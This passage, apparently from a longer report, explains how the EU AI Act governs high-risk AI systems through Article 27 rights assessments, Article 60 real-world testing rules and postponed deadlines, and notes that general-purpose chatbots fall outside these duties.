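The EU's AI Act, the main law on these questions, does not require companies to test AI with the people it affects. Its strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to decide on welfare benefits, jobs and credit. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups could suffer, and what they will do if those harms occur. The Act's non-binding preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups where appropriate.

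Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before launch. The developer needs an authority's approval for its plan. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last up to six months and be extended once by up to another six. These rules protect people during a trial but do not require anyone to hold one. Requiring consent can distort the results, as patients' refusals may have done in the Thai eye clinics.

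Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier date therefore applies to the assessments under Article 27.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any large-scale risks, all of which they can do in a laboratory. A woman might ask a general chatbot how to stay safe from her husband. The chatbot is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so its developer has no duty under Article 27 to consider what women in her position need.
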